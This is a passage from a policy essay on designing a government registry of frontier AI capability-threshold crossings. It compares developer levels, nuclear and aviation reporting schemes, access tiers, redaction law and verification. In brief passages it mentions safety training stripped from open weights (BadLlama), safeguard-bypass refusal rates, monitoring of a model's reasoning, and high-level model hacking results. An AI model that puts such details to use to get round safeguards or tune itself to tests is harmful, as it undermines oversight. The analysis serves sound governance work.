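A short description beside the category can explain what the model can do, and chemical law has a useful rule for writing one. According to EPA's *Guidance for Creating Generic Names for Confidential Chemical Substance Identity Reporting* (2018), a company that keeps a chemical's identity secret must give the public a "generic name". The name should reveal as much of the chemical's identity as practicable and mask only the confidential parts of its structure. For example, a company might call 4-chlorobenzoic acid "halobenzoic acid". Chemists would know that it was benzoic acid with a halogen attached, but not which halogen or where.

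Before manufacture begins, a company can propose several generic names for a chemical to EPA. Within 30 days, EPA tells the company either that one is adequate or that they need to discuss it further. A registry could work the same way. Harrow would write a full description of what Harrow-3 can do, remove only the parts that expose the test, and send the result to an official who could ask for more. Harrow would then have to defend each omission, which it wouldn't if it wrote the public description from scratch. The comparison has limits, because chemists have standard ways to mask part of a molecule and nobody has similar rules for capabilities.

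Secrecy claims also need checking. EPA's *Generic Names for Confidential Chemical Substance Identities* (2015) warns that a substance's presence on the confidential list doesn't mean the agency has found the company's claim valid. Since Congress tightened the law in 2016, companies have generally had to justify keeping a chemical's identity secret when they make the claim, and protection normally ends after ten years unless they justify it again. A claim made before manufacture lasts only until the company starts producing the substance commercially and the substance becomes eligible for the inventory. The company must then take further steps to keep the identity confidential.

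Ten years is far too long for an AI registry, since few tests stay useful for even two. It would make more sense to tie a claim's expiry to an event. Harrow's claim to hide a phrase describing its test could end when Harrow retires the test, unless the phrase is dangerous in itself.

### Where a description becomes a hint

OpenAI has described Astra's hacking ability in public at three levels of detail. The table paraphrases them from OpenAI's September announcement.

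| Detail | Description | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | The model can discover flaws that nobody knew about in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them, with no human directing it along the way | What kind of danger to prepare for |
| Formal threshold | The model can, without human help, produce working attacks on unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems; or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal | Exactly which promise the developer must now keep |
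| Test results | The model took over a computer when a hardened browser opened a web file, and it turned an ordinary user account into full control of a hardened operating system | Which targets the testers chose and how the attacks began |

The description starts to hint at how the test works when it goes beyond the formal threshold to the test results. The two conditions in the threshold come from a framework that OpenAI had already published, so repeating them reveals nothing new about how the company tested Astra. The browser and the operating system, however, are details of the test. If this had been a secret government test, naming them would have helped other developers tune their models to it.

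Test results can also point attackers towards real weaknesses. OpenAI's set of 20 recent flaws came from V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The company announced that Astra had found and used two previously unknown flaws during that test, and that it was still reporting them to V8's maintainers. Anyone who read the announcement that day could infer where to look for flaws that might still be unfixed. The hint was probably small, because skilled attackers already study V8 closely, and the results helped outsiders judge OpenAI's conclusion. A registry would repeat such hints for every model and gather them in one place.

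A simple check is whether someone could have written the description before the test began. Both of the broader descriptions of Astra pass because they follow from the threshold. The description of the browser attack fails. Harrow could likewise write that Harrow-3 may be able to attack well-defended industrial networks without guidance, but it should leave out the water companies.

The check doesn't work if the threshold is secret or too specific. For the NSA's classified cyber determinations, the entry might have to give only the category. In Harrow's case, the check also means that officials would have to warn the water companies, which most need the warning, through a channel other than the short description.

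### Why levels from different developers don't match

Readers could easily go wrong by equating levels, as the example of Claude Opus 5.5, released by Anthropic in September 2026, shows. Anthropic (2026) treats the model as having reached CB-1, its threshold for models that could give significant help to a person with basic technical training who wanted to make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. It concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons.

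OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology and chemistry, but not Critical. High applies to models that can give novices meaningful help with known severe threats, and Critical includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. A reader could reasonably assume that CB-1 equals High and CB-2 equals Critical, and that the two models have the same abilities.

The companies reached their conclusions differently. For its High threshold, OpenAI compared Astra's scores on four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting with reference scores based on human experts' performance. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5.5 was broadly as capable as earlier models it had already treated as reaching CB-1.

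Their approaches to the upper thresholds differ even more. OpenAI gave Astra four tasks that involved predicting the results of laboratory experiments, such as how changing a protein would affect its function. Anthropic relied heavily on experts who tried to use Opus 5.5 for novel weapons work. They found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research after reading only the abstracts, and made mistakes that a non-specialist would miss. Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't replace scarce human expertise. A model that was excellent at prediction but had no original ideas could pass OpenAI's indicator tests for Critical and still fall short of CB-2.

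Even models from the same company can share a level but differ in capability. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 as CB-1 models. But it estimates that Sonnet 5.5 is much less able than Opus 5.5 to help with novel weapons, and it restricts more biology research on Opus 5.5 than on the other two.

Anthropic's labels could also mislead readers who compare their numbers. The company says it released Opus 5.5 with "ASL-3 protections" and treats it as having "CB-1 capabilities". ASL-3 is a set of safeguards and CB-1 is a level of capability, so the 3 and the 1 are on different scales.

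A threshold's name can also change meaning over time. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic used to define CB-2 in terms of help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under version 3.3 of its policy, a model meets the threshold only if it could do the work of world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but an entry that recorded only "CB-2" would still leave readers unsure which definition the company had used.

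An entry should therefore give the developer's own level, the threshold's wording, the framework version, and the level's place in the developer's system, such as "upper of two". Where the registry has a shared description of the capability, readers can make limited comparisons between companies without treating their levels as equal. The shared description is essential for cyber because Anthropic has no cyber threshold.

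### The case of the nuclear event scale

A single numbered scale would be much easier to read. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the Nuclear Energy Agency created one in 1990, the International Nuclear Event Scale, to help the public understand how serious a nuclear event is. It runs from 0, for an event with no safety significance, to 7, for a major accident. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each step is meant to represent a roughly tenfold increase in severity. The country where the event happened decides the rating.

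The scale drew criticism after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011. Japanese authorities first rated the accident 4, then raised the rating to 5 a week after the earthquake and to 7 in April. The last change reflected a new estimate of how much radioactive material had already escaped, but many people thought it meant the accident was getting worse. It also gave Fukushima the same rating as the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Japan's nuclear regulator estimated that Fukushima had released only about a tenth as much radioactive material, but the scale could not show this difference because 7 is its highest rating.

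An AI scale would have the same problem at the top. Critical is OpenAI's highest level, so a future model that was far better at hacking than Astra would also be rated Critical. Regulators could add new shared descriptions as models improve, which is easier than adding an eighth level to a scale that the public already knows.

Nuclear officials rate events that have already happened, and they can use physical quantities such as the amount of radioactive material released. There is no common unit for how much an AI model could help an attacker. If a registry gave Astra a 6 for cyber and Opus 5.5 a 4 for weapons, readers would conclude that Astra was more dangerous, with no evidence for the comparison. Written descriptions take longer to read than numerical ratings, but they are less likely to produce false rankings.

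The nuclear scale still has two features worth copying. Its levels have fixed public definitions, and officials can issue a provisional rating before they know everything. Fukushima shows that such a rating has to be labelled "provisional" wherever it appears.

### The basis of a finding and who checked it

"Measured" should mean that the developer has concluded from its evidence, including any expert assessments, that the model meets the threshold. The other two answers are "precautionary", for designations the developer hasn't confirmed, and "government-determined", for decisions such as the NSA's, where the developer may not know the reasons.

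Many findings also rest partly on another model's results, and the form should link to the earlier entry when they do. For example, Anthropic used only automated tests to assess Haiku 5.5's chemical and biological abilities because the model is not at the frontier. It then reasoned that Haiku 5.5 could not have reached CB-2, since more capable models had not. This is sensible, but abilities don't always rise together. Haiku 5.5 did better than two of Anthropic's larger models on one part of one test, which involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. If Anthropic later changed its mind about the more capable models, officials would need to know which other findings depended on them.

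The outside review field has to distinguish between testing the model and checking the developer's decision. Anthropic reports that METR's external testing supported the company's conclusion that Opus 5.5 had not crossed the AI research threshold. METR's name would be misleading on the chemical and biological entry, because the testing supports the AI research conclusion instead. The UK's AI Security Institute examined how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning. It had limited time, didn't complete its tests of the model on longer tasks, and made no overall claim about whether people could monitor the reasoning. An entry that listed only the institute's name could suggest far more approval than the institute gave.

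### Deployment, safeguards and updates

Six deployment states should be enough: limited internal use, wide internal use, restricted outside access, general release, downloadable weights, and withdrawn. Downloadable weights need their own state because users can remove the safeguards. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) cites BadLlama, a version of Meta's Llama 2 whose safety behaviour researchers easily removed by further training. A list of safeguards in such a model's entry would mean much less than the same list in Astra's. Withdrawing the model would not help much, because people would keep their copies.

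The developer could choose its safeguards from a list of general types, such as training the model to refuse requests, filtering harmful conversations, monitoring accounts, limiting who has access, and protecting the weights. The entry should leave out success rates. OpenAI announced that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards. An attacker could infer that about one attempt in twelve gets past the model's own refusals, although the company has other protections behind them. Officials who need the figure can find it in the evaluation file.

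McKernon and colleagues propose that developers confirm or update their entries twice a year. Entries on threshold crossings should be reviewed at least that often, and sooner after a new threshold, a large gain in ability or a change in deployment.

Amendments should add to an entry without replacing the old text. The change log in OpenAI's system card for Astra is a good start. Between 9 and 29 September, it recorded corrected health-test scores, clearer descriptions of the alignment tests, and new appendices. OpenAI also removed a chart it thought was confusing. A company can revise its own document this way, but a registry should keep the original version of anything it corrects.

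### What stays out

An entry should leave out the following:

- test tasks and prompts
- scores and cut-offs
- elicitation techniques, which are the methods testers use to draw out everything a model can do
- the names of specific weapons, pathogens, targets or software flaws

Test scores belong in the evaluation file, not the registry entry, because they reveal the test and can mislead anyone who doesn't know how they were calculated. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and the company's threshold for concern is 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. An entry with only one of these scores would be misleading, and explaining both would partly describe the test.

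Elicitation techniques deserve protection because they can also help criminals. For some of its biology tests, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of Astra that is less likely to refuse requests. An entry can safely mention that testers used such a version, but it should not explain how they made it.

### What a broader registry would collect

McKernon and colleagues wanted governments to collect much more. Their proposed registry covers frontier models in general, whether or not they are known to be dangerous. Developers would report each model's size, the computing power and types of data used in training, its general design, its security and its intended uses. They would also have to share "the mechanism and results" of the evaluations they had run, although the proposal wouldn't require any particular test. The researchers' examples include the method of each evaluation, its scores,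 the results for individual questions where possible, and successful attempts to get around the safeguards.

The most serious drawback of a registry that records only crossings is that officials can't see a model getting close to a threshold. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on an Anthropic test built from engineering problems that its staff had solved, and the company thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score 85%. Officials with access to such scores could track how close each new model came to that level. With entries only for crossings, they would have seen nothing in September and then a declaration in November that Anthropic had met its AI research threshold. Status reports wouldn't help much, because "tested and not crossed" covers both a model that narrowly missed the threshold and one that failed completely.

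Outsiders would also find it harder to challenge a company's conclusions. MCNAIR published an independent assessment of Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. Using public evidence, it pointed out how heavily the finding relied on labor-intensive evaluations, and that the newest automated CB-2 test it knew of dated from May. Nobody could make those criticisms from an entry with only a level, a date and the word "measured". Outsiders could still make them as long as companies kept publishing system cards, so companies should not use a registry as a reason to stop publishing them.

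The broader registry that McKernon and colleagues propose could leak, a risk they recognise when they discuss hardware. They advise against collecting details such as the locations of data centres, because saboteurs could use them and governments sometimes lose sensitive records. They cite the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected 22.1 million records. The same argument applies to tests, because a database of every developer's methods and results would be valuable to spies and to any company that wanted its models to score low. McKernon and colleagues would protect this information by keeping the registry confidential and secure. A narrower registry would never collect it, so officials would have to go to the developer when they needed more.

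The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who co-authored the proposal, develops the idea further in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). She argues that governments can't regulate models they don't know about. Her registry would start with the most advanced models because governments know least about them, not because officials have found them to be dangerous. Developers would tell the government in confidence how they built a model, what tests they ran, and what they know about its capabilities and risks.

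Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, much as employers check that someone is allowed to work. If officials found a serious enough risk, they could quickly halt the model's use by suspending its registration. Hadfield suggests that a customer's software might check the registration each time it calls the model.

Hadfield's registry would provide the full list of models, and a registry of crossings could use the same identifiers to record which of them had reached a threshold. But a crossing shouldn't automatically suspend a model's registration. Developers already have reasons to avoid an entry, and they would have a much stronger one if an honest precautionary designation could immediately take their product off the market. Suspension should require a separate decision that also considers the model's safeguards.

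### Two sample entries

The table shows what the form would contain for Astra's cyber crossing and Opus 5.5's chemical and biological crossing. The answers come from the companies' announcements and published summaries, and "blank" marks questions those sources don't answer.

| Field | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Blank, since no registry exists to issue one | Blank, for the same reason |
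| Developer | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Model and version | GPT-6 Astra; exact internal version blank | Claude Opus 5.5; exact internal version blank |
| Date of determination | 6 August 2026 for the precautionary finding; date of the confirmed decision blank (announced 1 September) | Blank |
| Capability category | Cyber; OpenAI's name is "cybersecurity" | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; Anthropic's name is "chemical and biological weapons" |
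| Level | Critical, the upper of two levels: can attack many hardened systems through unknown flaws without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal; framework version blank | CB-1, the lower of two thresholds in this category: can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make known weapons; framework version blank |
| Basis | Precautionary at first, later measured | Precautionary, based partly on the treatment of earlier models |
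| Who determined it | OpenAI; committee blank | Anthropic; committee blank |
| Outside review | Irregular tested the model's hacking ability; review of OpenAI's decision blank | Blank for this threshold |
| Deployment state | General release, with advanced cyber functions limited to approved users | General release |
| Safeguards | Refusal training, misuse filters, tighter limits for high-risk accounts, monitoring of the model's actions, protection of the weights | Real-time filters and limits on biology research that could also serve harmful ends |
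| Next review | Blank | Blank |
| Amendments | 1 September: confirmed as Critical. 3 September: release began. 29 September: "dots" agents added | Blank |

The missing date for Opus 5.5 matters most, because without it nobody outside Anthropic can tell how long the company used the model internally after deciding to treat it as CB-1. Developers could fill in most of the other gaps in a few minutes, but they may not have set a next review date.

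Each model also needs at least one more entry. Astra's would record the precautionary High designation in biology and chemistry. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic states that "Autonomy threat model 1 is applicable", which appears to refer to its threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. If so, the loss-of-control entry would have a category and a level, but whether the basis was measured or precautionary is unclear from the company's summary.

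## Deciding who sees each field, and when

The registry has to decide who can read each of the thirteen fields on the entry form, and from what date. Safety officials need to know that Harrow has an unreleased model that may be able to attack industrial networks, but Harrow's rivals, foreign spies, and people who trade shares in companies that make control systems would also like to know.

### Public, restricted and classified records

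Some version of most fields can be public, because the registry form already leaves out scores, tasks and cut-offs. The restricted record mainly holds facts that would reveal a product before its launch or show that a defence is unfinished.

| Field | Public record | What the restricted record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Temporary number until the developer announces the model | Permanent number from the start |
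| Developer | Legal name | A contact for officials |
| Model and version | Public names, or a temporary label | Internal version and any code name |
| Date of determination | Calendar date | Nothing |
| Capability category | Broad category and the developer's own name for it | Nothing |
| Level | Developer's level, the threshold's wording and a short description | Sectors that may need a warning |
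| Basis | Measured, precautionary or government-determined | Links to entries for unreleased models |
| Who determined it | Committee or agency | Nothing |
| Outside review | Reviewer and what it examined | Reviews that are still confidential |
| Deployment state | One of the six states | Any confidential deployment |
| Safeguards | General types already in place | Promised safeguards that are not yet in place |
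| Next review | Date | Nothing |
| Amendments | Log of changes to the public fields | Log of all changes |

The sector field comes closest to exposing the test, since "water" hints at what Harrow's forty networks imitate. Officials still need it so they know to warn water companies.

Only a few entries should need a classified record. If the NSA determined that Harrow-3 was a covered frontier model, the agency's reasons could give clues about the classified benchmark, so they would go in the classified record. The public record could still show the category, the date and the words "government-determined". Classifying the whole entry would be simpler, but many of the Harrow staff who had to act on the finding would lack the clearance to read it.

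### Publishing now, later or only in totals

Harrow's committee made its decision on Monday 2 March. If developers had four business days to file, officials would have the entry by Friday 6 March. The public could see the entry the same day, see it when Harrow releases the model on 1 September, or see only a yearly total of crossings that includes Harrow-3.

Immediate publication would give the water companies 179 more days to repair their systems than publication at release. It would also stop officials from withholding bad news. But the security risk is highest in the first few weeks. On 6 March Harrow has only begun to secure the model's weights, and thieves would learn from an entry that the weights are worth stealing before Harrow finishes that work.

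The commercial harm is harder to judge. A rival that learned of Harrow-3 in March might rush out its own model or cut its testing short. OpenAI announced its finding on Astra within a day, so at least one developer has found this risk acceptable. But OpenAI announced it voluntarily and released the model four weeks later, while Harrow would be giving rivals six months' notice.

An entry could raise or lower share prices, since investors might see a very capable product or an expensive liability. It could also hurt other companies, such as makers of the control systems that Harrow-3 can attack. Delaying publication doesn't remove this problem, because people who can read the restricted record could trade on it. The STOCK Act of 2012 bars members of Congress and federal employees from using confidential information from their jobs for private profit. The registry could support that law by logging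 who opens each restricted record. It could also publish new entries after the markets close.

A reasonable compromise is to give officials the restricted record at once and to publish the public record on the earliest of three dates: the developer's own announcement, the model's general release, or six months after the determination. Harrow-3's entry would become public on 1 September, a day before the six months ran out. Astra's would have appeared as soon as OpenAI filed it, because the company had already announced the finding. The six-month limit matters most for models kept in-house. The FRONTIER Act has no such limit for models that developers supply under confidentiality terms for security reasons, so a model with only confidential customers might never get a public report.

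An official could extend the delay for a fixed period if they stated a security reason. The published entry would show how long the delay lasted and who approved it. During the delay, officials could tell water companies to close certain weaknesses without naming Harrow. Executive Order 14409 may already provide a channel for this. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that the order calls for a clearinghouse connecting AI companies with agencies including the Treasury and the Pentagon.

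### Why anonymous totals fail

A yearly total with no names can avoid these harms only if it covers enough developers to hide each one. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary send Congress and the president anonymised, aggregated information about safety incidents every year from 2028. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an advocacy group's blueprint for federal law, proposes an annual aggregate report on the automation of AI research. The blueprint would apply to only "a handful" of developers, too few for a total to hide any of them.

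Suppose a registry covers six developers, Harrow and five others called A to E. It reports that three of the six crossed a cyber capability threshold last year. An outsider can then go through the companies' announcements and system cards.

| What the outsider knows | Possible sets of three developers |
|---|---|
| The total: three of six | 20 |
| A has announced a crossing | 10 |
| B has announced a crossing | 4 |
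| C's system card reports no crossing | 3 |
| D's system card reports no crossing | 2 |
| E's system card reports no crossing | 1: A, B and Harrow |

The outsider has identified Harrow without any leak. A total of zero or six would by itself have revealed everybody's result. Rivals can identify Harrow more easily than an outsider can, because each one knows its own result. Quarterly totals would make it even easier. If the total rises by one in a quarter when only Harrow had a new model, the increase points to Harrow.

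Agencies that publish health statistics have rules for reporting on small groups. For example, the US agency that runs Medicare withholds any count of patients from 1 to 10. Under that rule, a registry of six developers could publish the number that had crossed a threshold only if it was zero.

Statisticians also protect people by adding random noise to a total. One standard method, differential privacy, limits how much a published figure can reveal about any one participant. At a common setting, it adds an error with a standard deviation of about 1.4. That error is negligible in a count of 100,000 but matters in a small count of developers, which would be wrong about 61% of the time after rounding. The noise would also give only modest protection. An outsider who thought there was a 50% chance that Harrow had crossed could become up to 73% sure after seeing a single noisy total, and each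 new total could increase that certainty.

Totals can still show how well the registry works, for example by counting late entries. But they can't keep a developer's crossing confidential, so a fact too sensitive to publish under Harrow's name is also too sensitive to publish anonymously as one of three.

### Redactions, exemptions and limits on use

California's SB 53 lets developers redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the kind of material it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects. It must also keep the removed text for five years, but it doesn't have to send it to the state. If Harrow redacted too much of its cyber results, California would probably find out only by investigating.

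The FRONTIER Act, in the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, would fill this gap. Developers could redact for similar reasons, and also to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms", but they would have to publish a justification and send an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary. If a redaction in an outside assessor's report seemed too broad, the federal Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has joined the scheme, could ask the Under Secretary to review it. The Under Secretary would have 30 days and could read the original in private. The bill has no equivalent procedure for a developer's own transparency report. Its clause on yearly compliance audits also needs revising, because it gives officials a redacted report while the general rule calls for an unredacted copy.

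The justification for a redaction can itself reveal the test. "Removed: layout of imitation water networks" reveals far more than "Removed: details of a test environment". A registry could avoid this by having developers choose from a short list of standard reasons.

Anyone can request records from a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), so restricted fields need legal protection once they reach the government. The FRONTIER Act expressly exempts assessors' reports and their supporting material. Its section on developers' own reports has no matching clause, which would leave Harrow relying on FOIA's general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets. The bill would also let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and confidential reports on catastrophic risk. Fifty more offices could hold copies, and each would need secure storage.

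The AI Incident Reporting Act, the other U.S. House of Representatives bill, would protect reports much more broadly by exempting everything a developer submits from FOIA and from state and local disclosure laws. Even the word "cyber" in Harrow's report would be exempt, and the bill doesn't provide for a public record. A registry law could use the same exemption for its restricted record while listing the fields that officials must publish.

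The bill would keep a report out of evidence against the developer that filed it and stop opponents in a lawsuit from obtaining it. The developer wouldn't lose legal privilege or trade-secret protection by filing, and the limits on use would still apply if the Secretary passed the report to police or intelligence agencies. But Harrow would remain liable for the underlying danger if someone could prove the case from other information.

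ARI's blueprint proposes rules that suit a registry better. No developer would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone, but regulators could use what they found to judge whether the developer had followed its own framework. Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements, but not for errors they corrected themselves in good faith.

Congress might also see registry entries. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, ten congressional leaders would receive notices, within 48 hours in urgent cases. Eight of them hold posts that belong to the majority party in their chamber, because the bill includes committee chairs but not the senior minority members. The bill limits how agencies can use the reports they receive, but it has no similar clause for members of Congress. Its 30-day deadline appears to cover only supplemental reports, so a registry law should set a deadline for telling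 Congress about every new entry. The law could also include both parties' committee leaders, so that one party couldn't hide an embarrassing crossing from the other.

### The dispute over the secret testing framework

Executive Order 14409 shows how much officials can withhold when no law requires them to publish. The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under FOIA and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents.

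The administration appears to have explained little in public beyond a general concern for national security. A Semafor columnist defended the secrecy more fully, arguing that early access gives the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which could help it attack and defend, and that it would want to keep this knowledge private anyway. The columnist also doubted there was much to hide yet, because nobody can truly certify a model as safe. These are good reasons to protect findings about a particular model, but they don't explain why the list of capability categories should be secret.

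De Mooy would let the government classify specific technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. She wants yearly figures on how many models were reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. If officials restrict a model, they would have to promptly publish a notice giving the basis for the decision. Every review would end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length, or restriction under a named legal power. If the agency failed to report, it would have to notify an inspector general or Congress. She argues partly from the 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export control order in the summer of 2026, when customers learned without warning that the government could switch off a product they relied on.

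The statistics she wants would reveal a little about a secret test. If the government reviews five models in a year, announces restrictions on two, and then publishes figures showing that the other three passed, anyone who can name the five models knows all five results. These include the "not crossed" results that help developers search for a hidden cut-off. The agency could publish categories, durations and restrictions promptly, but disclose how many models passed only after replacing the benchmark. That would meet most of her demands while revealing little about the test.

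The administration also stopped a civilian agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), from publishing its model assessments. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to halt publication while the government implemented the order. The story also ran in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the center, by then renamed, had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress had started asking why. The halt is therefore well established, but the accounts of who ordered it come from unnamed people familiar with the matter.

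CAISI kept testing models after June, according to two sources cited in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Only the public lost access to the results. Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, a Republican like the president, asked Cairncross and the White House's science adviser to let the center publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). His *CAISI Letter* (2026) praised the center's public comparisons of Chinese and American models.

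A registry's public record could disappear if officials can tell the agency to stop publishing it. Congress could prevent this by specifying in the statute which fields are public and when they must be published.

### Confidential reports in aviation

Aviation has long encouraged people to report their own mistakes. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground, but United had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports.

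Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can submit reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts read each report and sometimes call the writer with questions. They then return the part with the writer's name, stamped as proof of filing. They remove identifying details before adding a report to the public database. The FAA can't use the reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

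A pilot who broke a rule can also avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA may still record the violation. To qualify, the pilot must have filed the report within ten days and had no other violation in the previous five years. The breach must have been unintentional and can't have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.

NASA receives roughly 100,000 aviation safety reports a year, so removing the names usually hides who wrote each one. NASA warns users that, because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports about a problem can't show how common it is. People who fear a penalty have an extra reason to report, and airline pilots file far more reports than private pilots do. A rise in reports may just mean that more people have heard of the system.

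A registry of crossings couldn't work this way. There are only six developers, so removing Harrow's name wouldn't hide its identity. Officials also need the name because a crossing creates duties for a particular company, whereas a lesson about a confusing landing approach is useful whoever made the mistake. And the FAA is lenient about unintentional mistakes, but Harrow set out to build a capable model.

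The aviation system is a better model for collecting reports from a developer's staff. Under a similar system, an engineer at Harrow who saw the nine break-ins and suspected that the safety committee never heard about them could report them to a body with no enforcement powers. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report safety incidents in confidence, but not threshold crossings. If only five people had watched the test, removing the engineer's name would offer little protection, and legal protection against retaliation would matter more.

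### Protecting information about critical infrastructure

The US Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 lets companies that own critical infrastructure, such as power plants and water systems, volunteer sensitive details about their weaknesses to the government and ask for protected status. Officials need training and a work-related reason to read protected information. It is exempt from FOIA and state disclosure laws. If the company submitted it in good faith, opponents can't use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. The protection doesn't cover the same facts when the government obtains them independently.

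The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies to report a substantial cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The law shields these reports from disclosure, lawsuits and most regulatory use. The AI Incident Reporting Act has very similar protections.

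CIRCIA's reporting duty starts only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed an October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026. The proposal would cover more than 300,000 organisations, though the final rule may be narrower. CIRCIA also requires CISA to publish anonymised findings every quarter. That is reasonable with so many organisations, but it would not be with only six because readers could more easily work out which one a finding described.

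The two cases differ in who is in danger. A water company that reports an attack is the victim, and publishing its weaknesses would mostly help the next attacker. When Harrow reports a crossing, it describes a danger that its own product creates for other people, including that water company. Those people have a claim to know about the danger, but nobody has a similar claim to see a map of the water company's network. A registry should therefore copy the rules for handling sensitive information, such as requiring training and a need to know, but not a general presumption of secrecy.

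The delay to CISA's rule is another reason to put a registry's first public fields in the statute and let officials add to them later. Congress left much of CIRCIA's detail to regulators, including which organisations had to report, and more than four years later CISA was still working on a final rule.

### Sharing with other developers and other governments

Other developers could use some of the restricted record. If Harrow-3 can attack industrial networks, a rival's next model may be able to as well, and the rival would want to test for it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to divide the information.

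| Information | Governments | Participating developers and independent experts |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods, computing power, data, and current or planned uses | Yes | No |
| Risk assessments, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards, security standards and risk management | Yes | Yes |

Only developers that contribute information would receive information from the others. Reports to developers and experts could leave out the contributor's name, while governments with good security would see it. The researchers admit that readers may be able to infer who wrote a report from the tests it describes. They suggest making voluntary commitments more credible by having developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they take part in good faith.

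Under the scheme, developers would share more than a registry of crossings should. In its biosecurity example, they send one another the methods of their dangerous-capability evaluations and details of how they adapted the models for testing. The boundary between the categories is also blurred, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge. A technique for making a model behave as intended can be both a safeguard and a commercial secret about how the developer trained it. A registry could give rivals early notice of the category, the level and the short description, which is enough for them to know what to test for. Even that might raise questions under competition law when the model is unreleased, so officials should send the notice, not Harrow.

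Reciprocity would matter less with a compulsory registry, because every covered developer would have to contribute anyway. But reciprocity could still attract foreign developers that the law doesn't reach, which might file entries voluntarily to receive warnings about their rivals' models.

Kolt and colleagues would also divide information within government, so that a cyber agency and a biosecurity agency each received what it needed. They want the recipients to have good security, technical skill, the power to act and independence. The renamed CAISI would struggle to meet all four criteria. The Associated Press reports that CAISI has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and two former officials told the AP that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, but notes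 that nobody is legally required to listen to them.

Their proposal has no scheme for sharing between countries. The American and British testing institutes have a memorandum of understanding on research and model testing, which could be a starting point. If Harrow had signed the EU's Code, it would also send European officials a Model Report on Harrow-3. A written agreement could cover sharing the restricted record with other governments. The receiving government would have to protect the record under its own disclosure laws, get permission before passing it on, and keep it away from its own AI companies.

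Some fields shouldn't be shared even with allies unless they have a specific need. A list of promised safeguards that Harrow hasn't yet put in place would help anyone who wanted to steal the model, and every additional copy is another chance for a leak. A foreign agency can protect its water companies with just the category, the level and the sector.

Governments would also need to coordinate what they publish. If the US withheld the date of Harrow's determination and the EU withheld the model's name, anyone who read both records would have both facts. The simplest solution is for the developer's home country to publish the entry and other countries to link to it.

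## Checking an entry without publishing the test

The registry leaves out the evaluation file, so the public has to rely on an inspector to compare Harrow's entry with the evidence. The inspector would check whether the committee made this decision on 2 March for the reasons given, and whether the test was sound, since a test on forty badly built networks would reveal little about real water companies. Harrow may also have crossed other thresholds that it never reported.

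Four methods of checking can help. None of them requires Harrow to publish its networks, and none settles everything.

| Method | Is the entry true? | Was the test sound? | Are crossings missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement with penalties | Makes lying risky but proves nothing | No | Only deters omissions, if the signer must also state that nothing is missing |
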